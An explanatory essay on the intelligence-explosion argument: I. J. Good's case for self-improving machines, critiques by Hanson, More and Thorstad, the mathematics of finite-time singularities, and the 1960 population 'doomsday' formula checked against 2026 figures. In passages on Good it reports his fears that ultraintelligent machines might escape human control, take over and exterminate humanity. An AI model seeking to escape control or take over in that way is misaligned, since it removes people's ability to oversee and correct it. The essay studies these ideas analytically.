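# The intelligence explosion, the singularity analogy and the limits of prediction

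## What singularity, horizon and prediction mean

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by machines that design better machines. The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in 1965, when he argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at building machines. "Technological singularity" is a looser term that writers have used since the 1980s for the moment when technology produces superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Many add that nobody can foresee what happens afterwards.

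The idea of a singularity combines two claims. The first is that machine intelligence will rise explosively once machines do the designing. The second is that people today cannot know what the world will be like after that. Writers often argue for the first and then simply assume the second. The word "singularity" makes this easy because it suggests both ideas. In mathematics it can refer to runaway growth or to wild behaviour, and in physics it is associated with black holes, from which no information escapes.

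### Kinds of growth

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in every period, like the number of coins in a jar that gets one coin a day. It grows exponentially when it gains the same percentage in every period, so it always takes the same time to double. It grows super-exponentially when the percentage it gains keeps rising without limit, so it eventually overtakes every exponential. The table shows four quantities that all start at 1.

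| Year | Linear: adds 1 a year | Exponential: doubles every year | Super-exponential, always finite | Super-exponential, infinite at year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 128 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 32,768 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | about 2.1 billion | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | about 9.2 billion billion | no value |

A double exponential is an example of growth that always stays finite. In this example, a quantity doubles in the first year, quadruples in the second and grows sixteenfold in the third, with each multiplier the square of the one before. The quantity soon becomes enormous, but it has a finite value in every year.

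The last column shows hyperbolic growth, with the formula 6/(6 − t), where t is the year. It is the slowest of the four for most of the period and only catches up with the linear quantity at year 5, but its yearly growth rate rises from 20% to 25%, 33%, 50% and then 100%. The value reaches 60 at year 5.9 and 600 at year 5.99, and it grows without limit as t approaches 6. A date at which a growth equation gives an infinite value is called a finite-time singularity.

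A small change to a growth equation can determine whether its solution reaches infinity in finite time. The futures researcher Anders Sandberg (2013), in *An Overview of Models of Technological Singularity*, reviews two equations from the roboticist Hans Moravec in which X is the world's stock of knowledge. In the first, the proportional growth rate of X is 1 + log X, so knowledge grows a little faster the more of it there is. Starting from X = 1, the solution is exp(eᵗ − 1), a double exponential that stays finite at all times. If the logarithm is squared, making the rate 1 + (log X)², the solution from the same starting point becomes exp(tan t), which goes to infinity as t approaches π/2, or about 1.57. Someone with a few noisy measurements from the early part of either curve would have a hard time telling which curve they were on. Evidence that growth is speeding up is therefore only weak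 evidence that it is heading for a finite-time singularity.

Growth toward a finite-time singularity is explosive, but it is predictable until the date of the singularity. Anyone who knows the formula in the last column can calculate in year 0 what the value will be at every moment before year 6, and can identify year 6 as the date when the formula breaks down. The formula gives no value for year 6 itself. For a physical quantity, this usually means that some cause the equation left out, such as a shortage of materials, has taken over by then.

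### Singularities in mathematics and physics

The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Singularity* describes a mathematical singularity as a point where an equation goes towards infinity and stops giving meaningful results. The simplest example is 1/x, which equals 10 when x is 0.1 and 1,000 when x is 0.001, but has no value when x is zero. Mathematicians call this kind of singularity a pole. It is a mild defect because multiplying the function by x gives 1 everywhere except at zero, and we can fill that gap with 1 too. Other poles need a higher power of x, but some power always works.

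If a function has an essential singularity at z = 0, multiplying it by a power of z, however high, does not keep it bounded near zero. The term comes from complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. These numbers are points on a plane, so z can approach zero from any direction. The standard example is exp(1/z) at z = 0. From the right, the function is about 22,000 at z = 0.1 and grows without limit as z approaches zero. From the left, it is about 0.000045 at z = −0.1 and approaches zero. Along the vertical axis, its size stays at exactly 1 while its direction rotates faster and faster.

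The function takes every value except zero, infinitely often, in every neighbourhood of the singular point, however small. For example, exp(1/z) equals 7 when z = 1/(ln 7 + 2πik), where i is the square root of −1 and k is any whole number. Each k gives a different solution, and the solutions approach zero as k grows. The same method works for any number other than zero. The French mathematician Émile Picard proved in 1879 that near any essential singularity, a function takes every value infinitely often, with at most one exception.

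As a metaphor for history, a pole suggests progress that shoots upward. An essential singularity suggests a point near which almost anything might happen, depending on how one approaches it, which is closer to what people mean by an unforeseeable future. But the mathematics doesn't support the idea that such a future is unknowable. A pocket calculator can compute exp(1/z) at any point except zero, although near zero the answer depends very strongly on the exact point. If history were like that, a forecaster would need extremely precise knowledge of the present, which is a serious practical obstacle but doesn't prove that prediction is impossible.

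In physics, a singularity is a place where a theory's equations give an infinite value. For example, general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, gives an infinite density of matter at the centre of a simple black hole. Many physicists take such a result as a sign that the theory no longer applies there, and that a better theory would give a finite value.

An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole that no signal from inside can cross. It matters because it limits what outside observers can learn. It lies at a distance from the singularity, and the density at the horizon need not be infinite.

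Writers on the future also speak of a "prediction horizon", a date after which forecasts fail. Alexander Chislenko, a writer on technology, preferred the phrase "Concept Horizon" to "singularity" because a horizon implies an observer. This seems right, since an everyday horizon depends on where the observer stands and how high their eyes are. Saying that the future has a horizon is therefore a claim about today's forecasters, and it would take a further argument to show that no forecaster could see past it.

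### Von Neumann's remark

The earliest well-known use of "singularity" for human history comes from a secondhand account. John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped found computer science and game theory, died in 1957. In a tribute published the next year, his friend Stanislaw Ulam, also a mathematician, recalled a conversation with him about technology's accelerating progress and how it was changing human life. This progress seemed to be leading towards what Ulam called "some essential singularity" in human history, beyond which life as we know it could not continue.

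Nothing in Ulam's recollection shows that von Neumann meant "essential singularity" in the technical sense, though he certainly knew the term. Ulam was paraphrasing from memory, "essential" is also an ordinary English adjective, and the sentence has no mathematics to settle the matter. Ulam reported that human affairs could not *continue* as before, which is a prediction and, if anything, a bold one. He did not report von Neumann as thinking that the sequel was unknowable, which is the claim later writers attached to the word "singularity".

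The passage doesn't mention superhuman minds either. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted it in *Technological Singularity* and remarked that von Neumann appeared to be thinking of normal progress, not the creation of a superhuman intellect. Vinge uses the word "singularity" more narrowly. For him the superhuman intellect is the essence of the event, and without it there would only be a glut of technical riches. He took the term by analogy with general relativity, to name a place where a simple, smooth model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it. When critics objected in 1998 that the word suggests something becoming infinite, Vinge agreed that this was probably its greatest weakness and said he had never meant that.

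Sandberg complains that the name has led people to assume that the technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and that they may therefore dismiss the whole idea as unphysical. He lists nine meanings of the term found in the literature, from accelerating change to the point where growth starts to slow. One is progress that becomes infinite in finite time, which he says few people, if any, find plausible.

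### Bostrom's three claims

Most of the argument needs only three meanings rather than nine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated these three in *Singularity and Predictability* (1998), his contribution to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, an online discussion that the economist Robin Hanson organised. He called them Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability. Verticality is the claim that technology will at some time develop so fast that the curve of progress looks nearly vertical. Superintelligence is the claim that people will create superhuman artificial intelligence. Unpredictability is the claim that beyond some point in time we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

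Bostrom thought that Vinge believed all three claims, but could not tell whether they were all part of the definition. If superintelligence arrived and progress became nearly vertical, but forecasters had described the result rather well, one could say either that a singularity had occurred and Vinge was partly mistaken about it, or that none had occurred. Bostrom considered this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people do not talk past each other.

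The claims are separate because each could be true while the other two are false. Verticality, for example, could be true on its own. Sandberg observes that extremely rapid growth becomes likely if "mental capital" can be copied, for instance by emulating human brains in software. A billion copies of competent engineers, working day and night, might advance technology at a tremendous rate even if none of them was cleverer than the people they were copied from. Since the copies would have familiar human wants, an outsider could guess a good deal about what they would build.

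A superintelligence might have to wait for the rest of the world. A drug trial that takes five years because the disease takes five years to develop would take a brilliant investigator five years too. The same goes for growing trees and for most of the work of building a power station. People disagree about how far clever planning could shorten such delays, but the definition of superintelligence doesn't imply that it could shorten them all, and Vinge described Verticality only as a plausible side effect of superintelligence. Such a slow transition might leave plenty of time to watch and make forecasts.

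History offers a near example of Unpredictability without the other two. A monk asked in 1300 to describe the Europe of 1900 would have got most of it wrong, even though no superhuman mind appeared in the intervening centuries and progress never came close to vertical. Small changes over six centuries were enough to make the future that hard to predict. He could still have been right about a few things, such as rivers, hunger and inheritance, so the case falls short of Bostrom's definition, under which nothing beyond physics is foreseeable.

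That definition is very demanding, as Bostrom pointed out. Unpredictability in his sense means both that we know little about the world after superintelligence and that such knowledge is impossible to obtain. This report uses the term "strong unpredictability" for this claim to distinguish it from the much milder observation that knowledge of the distant future is scarce. Bostrom doubted that strong unpredictability would hold even if the other two claims did.

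Eliezer Yudkowsky divided the subject along similar lines in a 2007 piece for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He described three "logically distinct" schools of thought about the singularity and held that their core claims support one another, while the strong versions tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster who draws a smooth, dated curve of progress through the arrival of superintelligence and beyond is making predictions about a period for which, according to strong unpredictability, none are possible.

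### What counts as a prediction

Predicting means assigning unequal probabilities to possible futures. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% has made a prediction, even if the day turns out dry. Few predictions are certain. Under strong unpredictability, nobody would have more reason to expect one future than any other. A forecast of 51% against 49% also counts as a prediction, though it is of little use, so it makes sense to ask how good the predictions on a subject are as well as whether any are possible.

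Predictability also depends greatly on how we describe the possible futures. If two fair dice, one red and one white, are rolled, each of the 36 possible results has a probability of 1 in 36, so no skill can favour any of them. The total is more predictable. Six of the results add up to 7 and only one adds up to 2, so a total of 7 is six times as likely as a total of 2. We can therefore have no idea which detailed outcome will occur and still know something about a summary of it, such as the total.

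Predictions of dates, actions and outcomes need separate names, because people can be good at one kind and bad at another. Suppose someone locked out of a flat has called a locksmith. "She will be here by nine" predicts a date. "She will start with the thin pick" predicts an action. "The door will be open soon after she gets here" predicts an outcome. Most customers know too little about locks to predict the action, but they can still be confident about the outcome.

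The other combinations are just as ordinary. A patient may know which tablet the doctor will prescribe but not whether it will work. A voter may know the date of an election years ahead but not who will win. Vinge's 1993 essay resembles the voter's case. He predicted a date, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, but he also described writers whose best extrapolations ended in the unknowable. He may have been wrong on either point, but the two are consistent, and an error about the date would not show that he was wrong about what could be known about the time after it.

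## Good's argument of 1965

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good (1965) judged it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he expected an intelligence explosion to follow. The century ended without such a machine, so he was wrong about the date, but his reasons for expecting an explosion don't depend on when the machine arrives.

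Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines". Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge kept this proviso when he quoted the passage in 1993. An online collection, organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, omits it without marking the cut, so Good's claim appears unconditional.

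Good also wrote that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way". He declined to guess what principles later machines would use, since ultraintelligent machines would design them. His argument does not rely on either remark, and he immediately went on to guess that people would probably build the machine in their own image.

### Earlier versions

Alan Turing, Good's wartime colleague at the British codebreaking centre Bletchley Park, had already said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, Muehlhauser (2012) credits Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion and dates it to a 1959 report.

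That report, Good's *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), grew out of a lecture at IBM. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, the company had hired him for a few weeks, partly to evaluate the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network. Most of the report is about neurons. Near the end, Good remarks that once somebody has designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, it can be put to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" will clearly occur. He adds that people would no longer need to work, and that the result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He therefore thought it important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

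The argument requires only that a machine be good enough at designing machines, which is a weaker condition than the 1965 definition. A machine that was bad at poetry but better than any engineer at designing machines could start the same process.

The 1959 report gives a separate reason to expect sudden change. Good thought that a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it was close to some critical size, and that the world would then pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many excellent ones. This could happen even if no machine ever designed another, so a sudden jump in ability wouldn't by itself be evidence of a self-improving loop. Good valued research on ordinary computers partly because he thought it would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

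Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described the route in more detail. He thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. With many times the money, people could then build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby, and with slightly more they could match the baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. An "explosive" development in science would follow. In a note, Good explained that "explosive" meant far faster than any science had developed before, which is a claim about speed and involves no growth equation or infinity.

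Good's predicted dates grew vaguer over the years. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In the 1965 paper he allowed until the end of the century, and in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) he spoke of a few decades.

### Survival and extinction

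The 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. The argument for an explosion does not depend on this claim and would work equally well if the machine were a disaster. Good hoped that the machines, though they would create social problems, might solve those as well as the problems "created by microbes and men".

Good seems to have later given up this hope. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat describes a short third-person autobiography that Good wrote in 1998 on receiving a Computer Pioneer Award. In it Good recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper and said he now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.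 Nobody read the text aloud at the ceremony, but Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant for many years, later gave Barrat a copy.

The IEEE Computer Society confirms that Good received the award that year. The autobiography, as Barrat quotes it, also repeats a sentence from the 1965 paper about man constructing the "deus ex machina" in his own image, as one would expect if Good wrote it. The report is credible, but it depends on Barrat's quotation from one unpublished document.

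Good had changed his mind about whether the machines would benefit people. The note gives no sign that he had stopped believing in the explosion, since a takeover by machines would still require very capable machines. He had already mentioned extermination in 1959, and in 1970 he had proposed an association to deal with the risks.

### The missing premise

Written out step by step, the argument runs as follows.

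1. An ultraintelligent machine is better than any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine is better than any human at designing machines.
4. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
5. So an ultraintelligent machine can design a machine better than itself.
6. The same is true of each machine in turn, so machine intelligence will rise explosively.

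The third step follows from the first two, and the fourth is an assumption about engineering. The fifth is reasonable but not certain. If people were good enough to design the first machine, a better designer with the same materials should be able to improve on it, unless the first machine is already as intelligent as a machine can be. Good considered this kind of limit in 1962, when he wrote that a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, just as businesses and countries can become too large. He thought it "odds on" that machines had no such limit.

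The sixth step doesn't follow. Each machine can be better than the last while the gains shrink so quickly that their total stays small. Suppose intelligence has a scale on which percentages make sense, and the first machine scores 1. The table compares three series of machines. In the first, each gain is half the one before: 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on. In the second, the gains are 10% divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. In the third, every gain is 10%.

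| Redesigns so far | Gain halves each time | Gain is 10% divided by the number of the redesign | Gain is always 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.155 | 1.155 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 1.206 | 1.248 | 1.611 |
| 10 | 1.213 | 1.330 | 2.594 |
| 100 | 1.214 | 1.667 | about 13,800 |
| Upper limit | about 1.214 | none | none |

If each gain is half the previous one, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the starting score, however many redesigns follow. With a constant 10% gain, the hundredth redesign is almost 14,000 times as intelligent as the original. The series in the middle column has no ceiling, but it takes about 620 redesigns to double the starting score, which is too slow to call an explosion. All three series satisfy the fifth step, because every machine in them designs a better one.

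Good's argument also doesn't specify how long each redesign takes. If each machine is 10% better than the last and every redesign takes a year, intelligence grows exponentially and doubles about every seven years. If the gains are the same but each redesign after the first takes 10% longer than the one before, intelligence grows only linearly, reaching twice its starting level after 10 years and three times after 20. Good therefore needs a premise about how large the gains are and another about how long they take.

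### Chalmers's proportionality premise

The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the premise about size in 2010. He used "AI" for a machine of at least human intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Each step holds "absent defeaters", meaning unless something stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers expected AI within centuries, and each later step within decades of the one before.

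Good's argument supports the step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers measures intelligence in units equal to the gap between the first AI+ and its creator. He assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, the first AI+ can create a machine at least one unit more intelligent than itself. That machine can do the same, and enough repetitions will exceed any given level of intelligence, including AI++.

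This argument does not require an explosion to reach superintelligence. If the first machine scores 1 and each redesign adds 0.1, the hundredth redesign scores 11. At one redesign a year, that would be a century of linear growth. A rapid rise requires larger or faster steps, and Chalmers has to argue for the speed separately.

He acknowledged that the proportionality premise could fail. The gains might halve at each step, as in his example of 10%, 5% and 2.5%, or greater intelligence might not make a system much better at design. However, he doubted that the gains would shrink like this, because small differences in ability sometimes produce enormous differences in results. Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person in Turing's position would have invented nothing of importance. The example shows that returns can be very high at one point on the scale. It is much weaker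 evidence about the twentieth redesign, when the inventions within a Turing's reach may already have been made.

Chalmers's defeaters include disasters, such as a nuclear war that destroys the industry the work depends on, deliberate prevention, such as a government ban, and lack of inclination, since the machines might not want to continue. Good had written in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. That could work, but the process could stop in so many ways that the conclusion is much weaker than Good's "unquestionably".

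### An engineer who makes himself smarter

Robin Hanson attacked the idea of constant gains in 1998. He imagined an engineer whose task is to make himself 1% smarter and then do it again. Hanson said that people who expect an explosion tend to assume the task stays equally hard while the engineer gets better at it. But a sensible engineer makes the easiest improvements first, so the next 1% will be harder than the last.

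Suppose the engineer takes 100 days to make himself 1% more intelligent, and his working speed rises in step with his intelligence. If every further 1% requires the same amount of work, each takes slightly less time than the one before, and infinitely many improvements would take less than 28 years in total. This is the runaway to infinity that Hanson was criticising. If each improvement requires 1% more work than the last, the extra work cancels the extra speed, so every improvement takes 100 days and his intelligence doubles about every 19 years. If each requires 2% more work, the first doubling takes 27 years and the second takes 54.

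Hanson was right that the task may get harder, but whether the engineer speeds up or slows down depends on whether the difficulty rises faster than his ability. Here the difference between a runaway and a slowdown is 2% of extra work per step.

To show that the growing difficulty of further improvement usually outweighs gains in ability, Hanson pointed to familiar kinds of learning. Schools teach the most valuable concepts first, so further years of schooling eventually add less. Factory workers improve quickly at first and then more slowly. Average IQ scores rose steadily over the twentieth century without accelerating. Computers made engineers far more productive, yet they didn't speed up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

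Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) gives the best reply. It argues that the key question is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much additional thinking one gets by using thought to create larger brains, faster brains or better designs for minds. In most of Hanson's examples, little or none of the gain goes into improving the brain. Learning to assemble a radio faster doesn't make a factory worker a faster learner. Chip designers improved chips for decades while their own brains stayed much the same, so Moore's law describes what human brains of a fixed design achieved. We can't infer directly from it what would have happened if every new chip had also made its designers think faster.

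Hanson's point about computers holds up against this reply better than his other points, because computers did help to design their successors. The usual explanation for why this did not accelerate progress is that computers helped with only part of the job, and people still had to do the rest at human speed. If so, an intelligence explosion may not happen until machines can do nearly all the work.

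### The pace of everyone else

The philosopher Max More, writing in the same year as Hanson, doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow human-level AI. He observed that humans haven't created anything smarter than themselves, and questioned why a machine of the same ability would do better. Running the machine faster wouldn't necessarily help, he argued, because a research community can already divide a problem among many people.

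Good had given a partial answer in 1965, while replying to the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden. Bowden saw no point in building a machine with human intelligence when people could produce human brains far more cheaply by having children. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that one costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent. Engineers can enlarge a machine, copy it, change its design and experiment on it in ways that are not possible with a human brain. But Good's cost estimate was a guess, and critics could guess instead that superintelligence would cost a million times as much.

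More also objected that a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of people and companies, and would mostly have to move at their pace. He noted that businesses used computers for decades before the productivity gains became visible. He expected a "Surge, not a Singularity", in which even great improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or centuries.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) takes up a related point from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process can run faster and the remaining tenth cannot, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. For example, if a machine takes 100 days to complete a redesign, spending 90 thinking and 10 waiting for a supplier to deliver chips, the redesign would still take 10 days even if the thinking became instantaneous.

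This limits how much time a machine can save in one process. It doesn't show that the next redesign must bring a smaller improvement, and a tenfold increase in speed could be dramatic. A clever designer might also find a method that needs fewer new chips. Some improvements need no delivery. If a machine can rewrite its own software and test it on computers it already has, suppliers and customers have little chance to slow it down.

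More's objection applies more strongly to the effects of an intelligence explosion on the world than to the growth of machine intelligence. A company might own a series of rapidly improving machines that the rest of the economy had not yet learned to use, and this intelligence explosion would have modest effects for a while. But if each new machine required a new factory and another round of investment, institutional delays would slow the explosion itself.

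### Thorstad's case against rapid growth

For the sake of argument, Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He rejects the assumption that their intelligence will then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is thousands of times greater than ours.

Thorstad points out that ordinary exponential growth might not be enough for an intelligence explosion. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. If intelligence doubled every two years, the same increase would take 20 years, which Thorstad still considers too slow. Good might not have agreed, because by "explosive" he meant only faster than any science had gone before. Many advocates, however, have something much faster in mind, and Thorstad says that such an extraordinary claim needs equally strong evidence. Until that evidence appears, he recommends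 giving the claim a very low probability.

Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back, so the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Chip research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies greatly increased their spending. Replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't replenish the supply of easy ideas.

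This is a better-documented version of Hanson's objection, and Yudkowsky's reply applies to it too. The chip figures show why falling research productivity doesn't by itself rule out accelerating progress. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in those 43 years. To keep this up while research became eighteen times less productive, companies had to double their research effort a little more than four times, or about once for every five doublings of transistors. If each doubling of transistors had also doubled the research effort, the loop would have produced far more effort than it needed, and progress would have sped up even as ideas became harder to find.

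Doubling the number of transistors on a chip may add only a little to the research that people can do. Machines that do research could make the link between better chips and research output much closer, but we can't infer how close from the history of Moore's law. The figures for drugs are much less encouraging than those for chips, because the fall in productivity came without comparable growth in the number of new drugs. If improving AI turns out to be more like finding drugs than like shrinking transistors, a self-improving loop could slow down soon after it starts.

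Yudkowsky looked to human evolution for evidence about how hard minds are to improve. Over a few million years, natural selection turned an ape with a brain roughly the size of a chimpanzee's into a human with one more than three times as large. The later improvements don't appear to have required vastly more selection than the earlier ones, and he took this as evidence that returns didn't fall sharply anywhere along the way. This is some reason to doubt that minds are unusually hard to improve, at least up to the human level. But the evidence stops at that level, where Good's argument begins. People also disagree about how much of human ability comes from better brains and how much from accumulated culture.

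Thorstad is right that anyone who predicts a particular rate of growth needs evidence for it. The very low probability he recommends also needs evidence, since it amounts to confidence that returns to self-improvement will be poor. Falling research productivity supports that view only if the decline is steep enough to outweigh the extra ability of each new machine.

### What would settle it

Good's argument on its own shows that if people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, and it isn't already at the limit of what is possible, then a still better machine is possible and humans are no longer the best designers available. This conclusion is important and doesn't require the proportionality premise, but it leaves open whether the next machine is 10% or 0.1% better, and whether designing it takes a week or a century.

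Whether an explosion would follow depends on how much each gain in intelligence contributes to the next once the easier improvements are gone. It also depends on the generation time, which is how long one round of improvement takes, and on how that time changes as the machines improve. Neither follows from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine, so researchers would have to estimate both from the results of actual attempts to improve AI.

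## The population equation that reached infinity in November 2026

We have little data yet on machines that improve machines, but we have two thousand years of rough data on human population growth, which also seemed to feed on itself. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), three researchers in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois, fitted an equation with a finite-time singularity to these data. In *Doomsday*, they wrote that the population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it went on growing as it had for two millennia.

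November 2026 has now come. Sada El-Balad's *الإحصاء يعلن وصول سكان مصر لـ 108.6 مليون نسمة* (2026) gives the latest United Nations estimate of 8.3 billion people worldwide on 1 July 2026, growing by 0.83% a year. The equation gives about 480 billion for the same day.

### The formula

If N is the number of people and t is the year, the formula is

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The .87 is a fraction of a year, so 2026.87 falls in mid-November 2026. Von Foerster and colleagues chose the three constants to fit 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. They gave uncertainties of ±5.50 years for the date, ±0.14 for the 1.79, and ±0.009 for the exponent, 0.990. The formula typically missed the estimates by about 7%.

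Because the exponent is close to 1, this is almost the same hyperbola as 6/(6 − t), with larger numbers. Each doubling of the population takes about half the remaining time. Doubling takes about a century when 200 years remain and about a decade when 20 years remain.

The exact date was a joke, since the estimate had an uncertainty of five and a half years. It was a Friday the 13th and would have been Heinz von Foerster's 115th birthday. The formula does reach infinity, but only because its percentage growth rate keeps rising, which people often misunderstand. On the day itself, Ta Nea's *«Ημέρα της Κρίσεως» η 13η Νοεμβρίου 2026* (2026) said that the population would have tended to infinity if it had kept growing at the 1960 rate. Steady growth at the 2% a year of the 1960s would have produced about 11.5 billion people by now.

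### How long the curve looked right

The table compares the formula with the actual population, in billions. The actual figures up to 1990 come from a table in Kremer (1993), *Population Growth and Technological Change*, and the later ones are United Nations estimates. TRT Haber's *Türkiye, dünyanın en kalabalık 18. ülkesi oldu* (2026) reports that the population reached six billion in 1999, seven billion in 2011 and eight billion in 2022.

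| Date | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | just over 6 |
| 2011 | 11.6 | about 7 |
| 2022 | 37 | about 8 |
| Start of 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |
| 1 July 2026 | about 480 | 8.3 |

For the first three decades, the formula's estimates were too low. In 1970 the world had 13% more people than it predicted, so anyone checking then might have expected doomsday to come early. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that the equation was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections.

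The trend broke in 1968, when world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year, only eight years after the article appeared. The population still stayed above the curve for another quarter of a century. IBTimes UK says it fell below the curve in about 1993, while the mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has it still above the curve in 1994. The difference is small enough that it could come from the choice of population estimates.

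The population's growth rate fell below the formula's before its total did. In the 1960s the population grew by 2.0% a year, while the formula required only 1.6%. In the 1970s both rates were about 1.9%. In the 1980s the actual rate was 1.8%, while the formula required 2.4%. The total still stayed above the formula's figure until about 1994, because the population had grown so much faster than required in the 1960s.

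After the crossing, the gap grew quickly. Moving the singularity to 2032, the late end of its error bar, still leaves the formula's estimate too high. With the other constants unchanged, it would give about 31 billion people for July 2026.

### More people, more ideas, more people

Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, and their numbers level off. Von Foerster and colleagues thought that people might be different because they can communicate and form coalitions. A larger population might then cope better with nature, live better and grow faster. In their equation, the percentage growth rate rises almost in proportion to the population, so doubling the population roughly doubles the rate.

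The economist Michael Kremer explained more precisely how this could happen. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large will make twice as many inventions. The growth rate of technology is then gP, where P is the population and g is the research productivity of one person.

In the second half of the loop, new ideas increase the population. Kremer assumed that for most of history, better technology raised the number of people rather than their incomes. If a new plough raised the harvest, the population grew until income per person fell back to its old level. With a fixed amount of land, each extra worker adds less than the one before, so a 1% increase in workers raises output by α%, where α is less than 1. A 1% improvement in technology can therefore support about 1/(1 − α)% more people,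 or about 3% if α is two-thirds.

Combining the two halves gives a population growth rate of gP/(1 − α). Since g and α are constants, the growth rate is proportional to the population, which is the same assumption made in 1960.

The link from ideas to people failed. People can have only so many children, so when technology improves fast enough, the population can't keep up and income per person rises. At low incomes, rising income tends to speed up population growth because fewer people die, but at high incomes people tend to have fewer children, partly because they spend longer in education and their time is worth more. The loop sped up until people became richer and had smaller families. New ideas kept coming, but more of their benefit went into living standards.

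Kremer published this explanation after the growth rate had been falling for 25 years, so it doesn't count as a successful forecast. But it explains why growth slowed without a famine or a collapse, and why births fell most in rich countries.

Biology would have stopped the curve before November 2026 if incomes had not. The formula gives population growth of 53% during 2024. Even with no deaths that year, this would have required more than one baby for every woman and girl on Earth.

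Von Foerster and colleagues wanted governments to stop population growth by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. According to IBTimes UK, the rate is now slightly below half, but the population is still growing because death rates have fallen too. According to a social media post that Ta Nea reproduced, the article helped to prove its own forecast wrong. The article may have influenced some readers, but the fall in the birth rate is weak evidence of that, since rising incomes would have lowered the rate anyway.

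### Tests on a million years of population

Kremer tested the mechanism on population estimates from one million BC to 1990. He found a strong positive relation between population size and growth rate, which should not exist if the growth of technology had nothing to do with population. Each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about 0.52 percentage points higher, and population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The 1960 formula implies almost the same figure, about 0.53. Leaving out everything before 200 BC made little difference, and three other sets of population estimates gave figures between 0.50 and 0.82.

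Population and its growth rate could have risen together for some other reason, so Kremer also compared separate regions. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time Europeans reconnected them after 1492, because they began with more people.

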